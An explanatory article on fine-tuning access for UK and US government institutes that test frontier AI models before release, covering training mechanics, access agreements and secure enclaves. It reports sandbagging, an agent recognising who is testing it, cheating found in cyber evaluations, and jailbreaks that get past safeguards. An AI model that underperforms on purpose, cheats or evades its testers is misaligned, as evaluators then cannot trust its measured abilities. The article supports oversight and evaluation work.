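# Fine-tuning access for government institutes testing AI models before release

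## Who tests AI models before release, and why they might want to train them

In pre-release testing, outsiders examine a new AI model before its developer offers it to the public. The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government institute that tests some of the most capable models, mainly for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Testers usually give the model questions or tasks and grade its responses. They may also want to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose, because training can bring out behaviour that questions alone do not.

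Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the same abbreviation. In an early account of its methods, the institute gave itself three jobs: evaluating advanced models before and after release, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It described itself as a "secondary check", not a regulator, and left release decisions to the companies. It had about two dozen researchers at the time and now has over 100 technical staff. In October 2024, the institute argued that one reason to put such a body inside the state is that it can bring national security expertise to its tests.

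The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI to develop tests and guidelines, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused it more on the commercial potential of AI while keeping its safety evaluations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to its official NIST page of that title, and the UK institute used this name on 12 October 2026 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*.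 The reason is probably President Trump's order to rename AI "super intelligence", which NASA was hurrying to obey that month, according to Dinner's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026). The centre's stated purpose includes leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, and it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The lack of a published American report is therefore weak evidence that no test took place.

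Neither institute can compel a developer to share a model. The UK institute relies on companies' goodwill, and only legislation would change that, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the British system. Twelve days after that report appeared, the Prime Minister was still offering companies the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In the US, NIST describes its arrangements with developers as voluntary agreements. Three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and one of them would require approval before any advanced model is released. That requirement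 would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, so American developers may feel less free to refuse even though the agreements are called voluntary.

### How developers make a model, and what fine-tuning changes

A frontier model, meaning one near the limit of what AI can currently do, is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. The weights start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, has it predict each next word or piece of a word, and adjusts the weights after each batch to make the right continuation more probable. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but mostly continues text. In the second stage, the developer trains it to behave as an assistant, using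 examples of good answers and rewards for completing tasks. This stage includes refusal training, in which the developer adds harmful requests and trains the model to decline them.

The public then uses the model through the company's servers, where separate programs can check its inputs and outputs. The AI Security Institute groups a hosted model's safeguards by location: safety training in the model itself, real-time monitors in the system around it, and access rules that can give vetted users a less restricted version. Developers sometimes also prepare a helpful-only model, a version without the training that teaches it to refuse.

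Suppose, to use a harmless example, that a developer considered bread baking dangerous. The model would have seen thousands of recipes and long discussions of sourdough during pretraining. Refusal training would teach it to decline when somebody asks why a loaf collapsed, and a filter might block any message that mentions yeast. Most of what the model learned about bread would still be in its weights.

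Fine-tuning takes the finished model and resumes the adjusting on a smaller, chosen set of examples. One step of it looks like this:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for all the weights before the step and θ′ for the weights after it. L(θ) is the loss, a single number that is high when the model does badly on the chosen examples. ∇L(θ) is the gradient, a list with one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases slightly. The minus sign moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, η (eta), is a small number that sets how far each weight moves. For example, with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.3 with a gradient entry of 0.2 becomes 0.3 − 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.2998.

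For text, the loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. Take the training example "Why did my loaf collapse in the oven?" with the answer "Overproofed", and treat the answer as one word. If the model gives that word a probability of 0.02, most of the rest going to some form of "I can't help with that", the loss is about 3.9. Should training bring the probability up to 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.5. Each step changes any one weight very little, and a training run strings together hundreds or thousands of steps. (In practice most developers use refined versions of the rule that adjust the step size for each weight separately.)

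Updating every weight of a frontier model takes a lot of hardware and leaves behind a complete second copy. Adapter methods avoid this. The best known is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W, and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

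W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Training changes only A and B, so deleting the adapter restores the original model. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first training step.

Before a model is released, a tester can send examples to the developer, which can train an adapter on its own servers. The tester can then question the altered model without either party moving the weights. A small adapter can express fewer changes than full fine-tuning can, so if it fails to make the model better at diagnosing loaves, full fine-tuning might still succeed.

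### Why a test by prompting gives only a lower bound

In 2024, the AI Safety Institute listed four testing methods: automated question sets; red-teaming, in which experts probe the model and try to break its safeguards; studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task compared with tools such as web search; and tests of agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks. A tester can run all of these on a finished model without changing its weights.

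A high score in such a test shows that the model can do the task, but a low score shows only that it didn't do it this time, in response to these prompts. The testers' best score may be lower than the best score anyone could get from the model with a given amount of effort, and the test doesn't show how much lower. Elicitation is the work of closing that gap. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 200 questions about failed loaves with a plain prompt, 120 when asked to reason step by step, and 140 when given a searchable cookbook and several attempts. A tester who stopped after the plain prompt would have reported 45% for a model capable of at least 70%.

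The gap between a model's measured and actual ability can be large even when testers don't train the model. In 2026 the AI Security Institute showed that standard tests limit how much computing power an agent can use, and that raising the limit changes both the agent's measured ability and how fast the most capable models appear to improve.

The lower bound holds only if the score S reflects the model's real ability. Lucky guesses, leaked test questions and cheating all raise S. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone has to read the transcripts before treating a high score as proof of ability.

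A model's score after training is still only a lower bound on what it can do, because a better training run may always exist. Training can also teach the model new skills, a problem that prompting mostly avoids. If a tester trains a model on 10,000 lessons about bread and it then scores 95% on a baking test, the lessons may have taught it to bake. Counting that skill is a mistake when estimating what the released model can do, but it is appropriate when estimating what a determined user could build from the model, provided that such a user could get hold of the lessons.

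### Four reasons to train

The most obvious reason to fine-tune a model is to remove refusals. A model that declines every question about bread scores zero, whatever it knows. Training it on a few hundred baking questions with straightforward answers may be enough to stop the refusals, but there are simpler ways to get around them. The developer can hand over a helpful-only model, though the tester then has to trust that it matches the release version in other respects. The tester can also look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the safeguards. In the UK AI Safety Institute's first experiments, conducted with the company Faculty AI in 2023, basic prompting broke a model's safeguards immediately and more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours. They also explored fine-tuning, but the institute gave no separate result for it. In February 2026 the institute, by then renamed the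 AI Security Institute, announced an automated method for producing jailbreaks that work against even the best-defended systems. Refusals alone are therefore a fairly weak argument for fine-tuning access, except where a jailbreak makes the answers worse or the model gives vague replies instead of refusing openly.

Training can also bring out ability that prompting misses, even in a model that is willing to answer. An assistant may have habits that suit customers but not the test. Asked about the collapsed loaf, it may offer five general tips when the examiner wants one diagnosis, or it may lose track halfway through a two-day sourdough schedule. Training on examples of committed diagnoses and finished schedules can correct this. How much it helps varies between models and has to be tested, but there is less to gain with a model that already follows instructions well. A tester with little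 time may get more from better tools and a bigger computing budget. It makes sense to start with a helpful-only model, so that the training examples build skill instead of undoing refusals.

A third purpose is to counter sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse on a test than it is able to. A model can do this selectively only if it has some sign that it is being tested. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed environment on its research platform, and the agent identified the organisation by name despite countermeasures. This was not sandbagging, but it shows that an agent can recognise who is testing it.

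Prompting is a poor remedy because a model that is holding back can keep doing so whatever the prompt. Fine-tuning on correct answers raises the probability of "Overproofed" whether or not the model would otherwise have given that answer. If the knowledge is already in the weights, a few examples may be enough to bring it out, and the score then rises sharply on bread questions that were not in the training set. A model without that knowledge should improve slowly, and mostly on questions like those it was trained on. This method requires correct answers, which testers may not have at the edge of human knowledge. They can instead reward the model for good answers it produces itself, but this fails if it never produces any. The UK institute has experimentally compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

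The last reason is to see what a customer or a thief could make of the model. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, so a customer could upload harmful training data disguised as harmless examples. Somebody who stole the weights could train the model with no filter on the data, and so could anyone if the developer published the weights. Here the tester should start with the release version, including its refusals, to measure how much effort it takes to undo them. A helpful-only model would not work for this test because it lacks those refusals. The tester's budget should also match the attacker's, since a hobbyist might have 200 examples and an afternoon, while a better-resourced attacker might have a large dataset and a rented cluster. Leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data would be a stronger defence than refusal training, but not necessarily a lasting one. In October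 2026 the AI Security Institute found that such filtering worked on open-weight protein models but might not hold up against fine-tuning.

The depth of access determines which of these a tester can attempt. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited capabilities, such as viewing some of the model's internal workings or fine-tuning it through the developer's systems. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model's internals, including its weights, and to its training. Fine-tuning therefore does not require white-box access, and a developer can allow it without handing over the weights.

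## What the agreements say about fine-tuning

None of the published commitments between AI developers and the two institutes includes a right to fine-tune a model. Developers have promised "access", sometimes "early", "priority" or "technical" access, but no public document defines these terms. The full texts of several agreements are secret, so one of them could contain such a right.

### The 2023 promise to the UK and the request for weights

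The first commitment came from a meeting at 10 Downing Street in May 2023. Rishi Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree that his government could test their models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) announced on 12 June that the companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

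A company could have kept the promise of "early or priority access" by offering either one. Early access comes before release, but priority access only puts the government ahead of other outsiders and could begin on release day. The purposes are broad enough to include fine-tuning, but the phrase does not indicate what a tester may do with the model. A week later, it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

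Officials in Downing Street were also unsure. TIME reported that the government had negotiated the phrase with the companies but not the technical details. The government might get the weights, copies of the models on government hardware secure enough for classified questions, or only a link to a model on the company's own computers, where the company could watch the tests.

The government asked the companies for their models' weights, and they refused to consider it. They had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights, their most valuable intellectual property, from theft. Giving them to one government would also make it harder to refuse the next, democratic or not. The government dropped the request after concluding that it could run the tests it wanted through a chat interface, and officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

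That conclusion was reasonable for question sets and red-teaming, but testers can't train a model through a chat interface. Fine-tuning on the developer's servers would have been a compromise, since the weights would have stayed there. TIME did not report whether anyone proposed it. TIME's account also relies partly on unnamed people, so what happened in the negotiation is less certain than what Sunak said publicly.

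The companies and the institute compromised over snooping. The companies would not log the institute's tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would keep classified information out of their prompts and use harmless stand-ins. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that a model that could give detailed advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

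These terms suit prompting better than fine-tuning. A server can process a prompt without keeping a copy, but training data has to stay on the developer's machines for the whole run, and the altered weights keep traces of it. A training set may also reveal more about what the testers are looking for than separate prompts would. An institute that wanted to fine-tune on a developer's servers would need a further promise covering both the data and the altered weights.

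According to TIME, the UK institute still lacked the infrastructure, expertise and access to examine the weights of frontier models in January 2025. Irving thought that some of the experiments needed for more confidence could only be run at the companies, at least with the access the institute had then. He said of access to the weights, "We will ask again, more intensely, if we need that access in the future." There appears to be no public record of a second request.

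### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Critics later accused OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies of breaking commitments to let the UK institute test their models before release. Others replied that nobody could produce the text of such a commitment.

The main document is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement. It names leaders of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

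The participants "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing. They acknowledged that models should be tested before and after deployment, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice. No company committed to handing over a model, and the statement does not contain the word "access".

In one passage, governments recognised their role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". For most of these companies that meant the United States, which gave American developers a reason to look to their own government for testing. The passage still preserved other governments' responsibility to protect their own citizens where a company deploys its model.

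British officials described the outcome in stronger terms. The UK government wrote in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the web page that introduces the statement, that the participants "have agreed to collaborate" on testing. It added in a press release that they had agreed governments have a role in seeing that external testing happens. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the outcome a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing models before release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". In May 2024, the institute's chair referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley" in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*.

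The sceptics are right about the statement itself. All the stronger accounts of what was agreed come from the British government, which had an interest in claiming success. The critics still have some basis for their case, because Sunak said publicly that the companies had agreed to give access, and the companies may also have made private promises. The dispute hardly matters for fine-tuning, since even "privileged access" doesn't specify what a tester may do.

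### The American memoranda of 2024

On 29 August 2024, NIST announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set up a framework for the US institute to receive "access to major new models" both "prior to and following their public release". This is firmer than the British promise of 2023 because it covers access both before and after release, not just one or the other. However, the framework may not oblige the companies to provide that access.

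The memoranda also provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and NIST expected "exploratory research" on advanced systems. Fine-tuning could be part of that research if both sides wanted it. NIST did not mention fine-tuning, weights or helpful-only models in the announcement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was no more specific when he welcomed an agreement on "pre-release testing of our future models".

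The memoranda may go into more detail than the press release, which is a summary. A NIST spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the agency would not share them because of "commercial sensitivities" (*OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*).

### The British memoranda of 2025

The UK institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed memoranda with three developers in 2025 and published them in full. The three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and deal mostly with other matters, such as public services and scientific research.

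Two of the agreements contain no clause on access to models. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties commit to continuing their research collaboration on the abilities and security risks of AI systems, through Anthropic's partnership with the institute. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is looser, because the collaboration "may include" joint safety research and a new programme for sharing technical information.

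Google DeepMind went further in December by agreeing to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months. "Technical" suggests more than an ordinary customer's account. It could mean fine-tuning, but it could just as easily mean a higher usage limit or direct contact with the company's engineers.

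A developer may have given access even if its memorandum has no clause about it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both let the institute test models before release by January 2025, as TIME reported, so the terms must be in another document or unwritten. Each of the three memoranda is also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, meaning it leaves them unaffected. That phrase leaves room for a separate contract with its own rules on confidentiality, security and what testers may do, but lawyers use it routinely, so it is not evidence that one exists.

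Google DeepMind and the institute announced a second memorandum, on research, on the same day as the first. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists "sharing access to our proprietary models, data and ideas". In UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the institute promises "shared access to data and ideas", leaving out models. The difference may only be loose drafting, so a single word in an announcement is weak evidence of what the memorandum covers. The memorandum itself does not appear to be public.

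Both sides name AI's effect on the economy as a research topic, along with monitoring a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Isaac and Larter add a third topic, models that follow instructions correctly but harm people's wellbeing. Work on chains of thought might well involve fine-tuning, because training can change what a model writes in its reasoning. But permission to train a model for a joint paper would not automatically extend to a team testing an unreleased model a few weeks before launch.

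### The American agreements of 2026

The US institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements cover "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research" and assessment after release. NIST had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Neither NIST nor the spokesperson said which terms had changed.

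NIST again did not mention fine-tuning, but it said that developers frequently provide "models that have reduced or removed safeguards". Testers do not need to train refusals out of such a model, but they still have other reasons to fine-tune it. NIST's statement describes what developers tend to do, which may be more than the agreements require.

The agreements support testing in classified environments, whereas British testers in 2023 had agreed to keep classified information out of their prompts. If the model ran on government computers, the institute could also keep its training data from the developer. NIST has not explained where the models run, who holds the weights or whether testers may change them. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests, so a right to fine-tune granted only to the institute might not cover all of them.

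NIST described the agreements as flexible enough to respond quickly to advances in AI, so the parties may be able to add fine-tuning without negotiating a new agreement. Flexible terms can also make it easier for a developer to offer less access.

The White House has also added a second set of voluntary testing rules. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could follow the order by allowing only three, which is little time to prepare data, train a model and test the result.

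In August the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework without disclosing its text, measures or starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Six AI companies then signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

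The White House's rules may come to matter as much as the US institute's own agreements. Officials at the institute were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Anyone who wants to know what American testers may do would need to see both the rules and the agreements.

### What the public can find out

The British government has declined to say even which models it has access to. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The minister declined to give a "running commentary" on the models the government was testing or had access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He added that the institute aims to publish results where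 it can.

No text of the American agreements or the British research memorandum appears to have become public since. Freedom of information laws in both countries have exemptions for commercially sensitive material and national security, but they also allow officials to release part of a document and black out the rest. A request for only the clause that defines access may therefore be more likely to succeed than a request for a whole agreement.

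Until such a text appears, the accurate description of fine-tuning under these agreements is "not reported" rather than "not allowed", because the public has never seen the terms.

### How to read an access clause

If a binding agreement promised only "access to major new models" before and after release, a tester could insist on sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs at some point before the launch, and again afterwards. The agreement would not guarantee any particular number of days, a helpful-only version, an account without filters or a view of the model's internals. The developer might also decide that an update was too small to count as "major" or "new".

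A right to train the model would be still harder to claim. "Access" ordinarily means being able to use something, and fine-tuning alters it. Someone with access to a model can ask it why a loaf of bread collapsed, but needs further permission to train it on 10,000 baking lessons. To grant a right to fine-tune, an agreement therefore needs a verb such as "fine-tune", "train" or "modify the weights of". Phrases such as "deeper access", "technical access" and "research collaboration" leave the decision to the developer.

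The verb alone would not be enough, because a developer could grant the right and still make it useless. A workable clause might read as follows:

> Starting at least 20 working days before release, the developer will enable the institute to fine-tune each covered model on data the institute chooses. The institute may fine-tune the release version and a helpful-only version. The developer will not screen the training data and will let the institute query the resulting model without input or output filters. The developer will delete the data and the altered weights when the institute asks. These terms override the developer's ordinary terms of use.

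The wording "will enable", rather than "may enable", creates a duty. The promise not to screen data matters because a developer's ordinary fine-tuning service may reject harmful examples, which testers of safeguards need. Filters around the finished model could also block the answers that the training was meant to bring out. The last sentence deals with standard terms of use, which may forbid this kind of work. The 20 days is only an illustration, and the parties would also have to agree on the training method, the number of runs and who pays for the computing.

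The agreement should also let the institute say publicly that it fine-tuned the model, and by what method, even if the results stay secret. Otherwise, an outsider reading the test report cannot tell whether the testers had no permission to fine-tune, had permission but didn't use it, or fine-tuned the model but weren't allowed to say so.

Even a well-drafted clause depends on the strength of the agreement around it. Anthropic reportedly withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK institute in September 2026 (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute but has since reversed that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

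Testers whose agreement lacks a fine-tuning clause can still ask the developer for permission to fine-tune. If the agreement is voluntary, an email from the developer permitting one training run on a named model with named data may be as useful to them as a clause in a memorandum.

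## Choosing what kind of access to ask for

A tester asking a developer for access to an unreleased model has to say what kind they want. The main choices are to query the version meant for the public, query a helpful-only model, fine-tune through the developer's servers, ask the developer to do the training, or work with the weights directly. Deeper access generally lets testers learn more, but it also requires the developer, or sometimes the tester, to reveal more.

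### Five arrangements

Querying the version meant for release, with its refusals and filters in place, shows what an ordinary user could get out of the model and how well the safeguards work together. But these queries are a poor guide to what the model can do. Safeguards may hide an ability, and usage limits may stop testers from collecting enough answers for reliable statistics, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

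A helpful-only model answers questions that the release version would refuse, so testers can see how much dangerous knowledge it has. OpenAI gave the UK institute helpful-only versions for its work on the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. A helpful-only model can't show whether refusal training works, because it hasn't had any. Testers can partly check that it is otherwise like the release version by giving both the same harmless questions and comparing the scores.

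Testers can fine-tune a model through the developer's servers. They upload examples, the developer's software trains a copy of the model on them, and the testers query the result. This can serve all four purposes of training, as long as the developer doesn't screen the examples or filter the answers. The testers can't look inside the model, and the service may limit their choice of training method and settings, perhaps letting them train only small adapters.

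Alternatively, the testers can write a specification and have the developer's engineers carry out the training. Engineers who know the model can use methods that a fine-tuning service may not offer, such as updating every weight. But the testers can't see whether the engineers followed the specification, and a company about to launch a model has little reason to try hard to make it look dangerous. As a partial check, the testers can include training examples that teach the model a meaningless habit, such as answering a nonsense question with a particular phrase. If the trained model has the habit, the engineers used the data, though they may still have trained the model badly.

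Testers have the most freedom when they hold the weights or work on the developer's premises. They can use any training method, examine the model's internal activity and repeat runs that went wrong. Working on the premises keeps the weights in the building, but testers have to follow the company's timetable and probably use its machines. Holding the weights requires expensive hardware, strong security and specialist staff. Neither arrangement automatically includes the filters around the model or information about how the developer trained it, so testers have to ask for those separately.

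| Arrangement | What the developer exposes | What the tester exposes | Who could see the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the release version | The abilities of an unreleased product | Its questions, and so what it is worried about | The developer, unless it agrees not to keep logs |
| Querying a helpful-only model | A version that will assist with harmful requests | Its questions, possibly more explicit ones | The developer, unless it agrees not to keep logs |
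| Fine-tuning through the developer's servers | A model that the tester can make more dangerous, and knowledge of which data does it | A full training set, with answers | The developer's systems must store it during the run, and staff could read it |
| Training by the developer | Very little | The training set and the method | The engineers who do the training |
| Working on the developer's premises | The model's internals, though not a copy of them | Whatever data it brings in | Possibly the developer, depending on whose machines the tester uses |
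| Holding the weights | The whole model, which it can never reliably take back | Almost nothing | Only the tester |

### What a helpful-only model leaves out

A helpful-only version addresses one of the four reasons to train a model, which is to remove refusals. Removing the refusal training doesn't fix vague answers or stop a model from losing track of a long task.

Access to a helpful-only version doesn't rule out sandbagging either. Giving wrong answers on purpose when it detects a test is different from refusing, and a model may have learned to do this at a different stage of its training. The helpful-only version could therefore give the same wrong answers.

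An institute also can't use a helpful-only model to find out how much work it would take a customer or thief to remove the refusals from the release version, or what further training could add. Someone with a large set of specialist data might train the model to be more skilled than the developer's helpful-only version.

### A vocabulary for access

Charnock and colleagues sorted access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Their black-box category is broader than the name suggests, and covers querying before release, snapshots of the model from earlier in its training, helpful-only versions, the raw chain of thought and the ability to switch off filters. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the tester's own data without screening, and lets testers see some of the model's internal activity and the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access also lets testers change the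 model's internal activity and fine-tune it with a custom loss function.

In ordinary fine-tuning, testers choose the examples but not the formula for the loss, the number that training tries to lower. A custom loss can include other aims. For instance, a tester who wants to remove a sandbagging habit while changing little else could use

L(θ) = L₁(θ) + λD(θ)

Here L₁ is the usual loss on the tester's examples, D measures how much the model's answers to unrelated questions differ from the original model's, and λ (lambda) is the weight on D. A large λ keeps the model close to the original, perhaps too close to remove the habit.

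The boundary between the categories varies somewhat. In one general definition, Charnock and colleagues put the ability to fine-tune under white-box access without saying which kind of fine-tuning they mean. It is therefore safer to request a specific activity, such as "fine-tuning on our own data", than to request "grey-box access".

They combined the categories with the information and time that testers need to form three access levels:

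| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning on custom data | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box, including custom loss functions | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test results |

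They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today, partly because OpenAI was already offering supervised fine-tuning on custom datasets in 2023. That shows a developer can run such a service, but it is weaker evidence about unreleased models. They found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. All of this comes from public information, so some testers may have had deeper access than the levels suggest.

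### What the EU's Code asks for

Charnock and colleagues also matched their levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can voluntarily use the Code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety and security. Signatories appoint their own outside evaluators, so the Code gives the British and American institutes no right to test anything, though the institutes can still quote it when they negotiate.

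According to the paper, the Code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. The chapter itself, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is worded a little differently. Signatories promise evaluators "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", to a model's activations (its internal activity), gradients, raw output scores and chains of thought, and to the versions with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The list includes gradients, which Charnock and colleagues treat as a deeper kind of access, but not fine-tuning.

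The chapter's appendix on model evaluations mentions fine-tuning in two other places. It gives fine-tuning as an example of how to bring out a model's full ability, and "fine-tuning attacks" as an example of the pressure under which signatories should test their safeguards.

A tester could argue from these passages that it needs fine-tuning access. Outside evaluators should have adequate access to test to the Code's standard, which requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and at least matches what the relevant misusers could do. If those misusers could fine-tune the model, a tester who can't fine-tune it falls short of that standard. A developer could reply that fine-tuning is only an example, that its own staff can do the training, and that the Code calls for considering security before granting deeper access. The tester's reading seems better if the developer sells fine-tuning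 to customers, but is harder to defend if only someone who stole the model could train it.

The match between the Code's terms and the three access levels is also debatable. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match best practice to AL1, the state of the art to AL2 and more innovative methods to AL3, and treat AL1 as the minimum. But the terms describe different ways of achieving a purpose, and a developer can't simply pick the easiest. The demand for state-of-the-art elicitation also fits badly with a minimum that excludes fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues accept that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

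### Keeping test data from the developer

Government testers have their own secrets to protect. TIME reported that when the UK institute began testing models on the companies' computers, some researchers worried that a company that could watch the tests might alter its model to hide unsafe behaviour. This concern led to the compromise on logs and classified information. The institute used harmless stand-ins for dangerous questions when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini Ultra before release.

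Signatories to the EU Code similarly promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the testers' express permission. It isn't clear that a training set counts as a test input, so testers should give the developer written permission to store it only for the length of the run.

Security specialists would prefer more logging. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that developers and evaluators log and review test sessions, and that developers look for suspicious patterns in the queries. The report, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, had support from Google and drew on 39 experts, some from AI developers. It covers private evaluators and researchers but not government regulators, so an institute may need different terms.

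The two sides could agree to log activity but not content. The developer would record when each account connected, how much computing it used and how much data left the system, and the institute would keep a list of who used each account. These logs would probably reveal an attempt to copy the weights. They might miss someone slowly copying the model's abilities through ordinary-looking questions, which a review of the queries is more likely to catch. That risk seems acceptable for a government tester with its own security vetting.

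### The secure-enclave trial

A secure enclave may offer a technical way to resolve this conflict. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents stay hidden even from whoever runs the machine. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute tried one. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to put them to the model. The enclave was meant to hide the questions from Anthropic and the weights from the institute, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025). Both sides had to approve the code before it could run, and the enclave produced certificates showing that it had run nothing else. Once the model and questions were in place, the test took less than two hours.

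The certificates rely on remote attestation. In the version that *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes, a secure chip measures the software as it loads, from the machine's firmware to the enclave's program, and signs the measurements with a secret key that nobody can extract. Each side can then check that the measurements match the program it approved. Researchers have found several ways to attack such chips, for example by inferring secrets from side effects of the computation, so an enclave reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it.

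The trial was small, and neither side risked a real secret. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the questions came from a public dataset. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, written with staff from Anthropic and the institute, calls it a pilot. Beers and Toner thought the basic research problems were solved but that the largest models would need significant engineering work. Anthropic could also read the institute's code, which may reveal something about a test.

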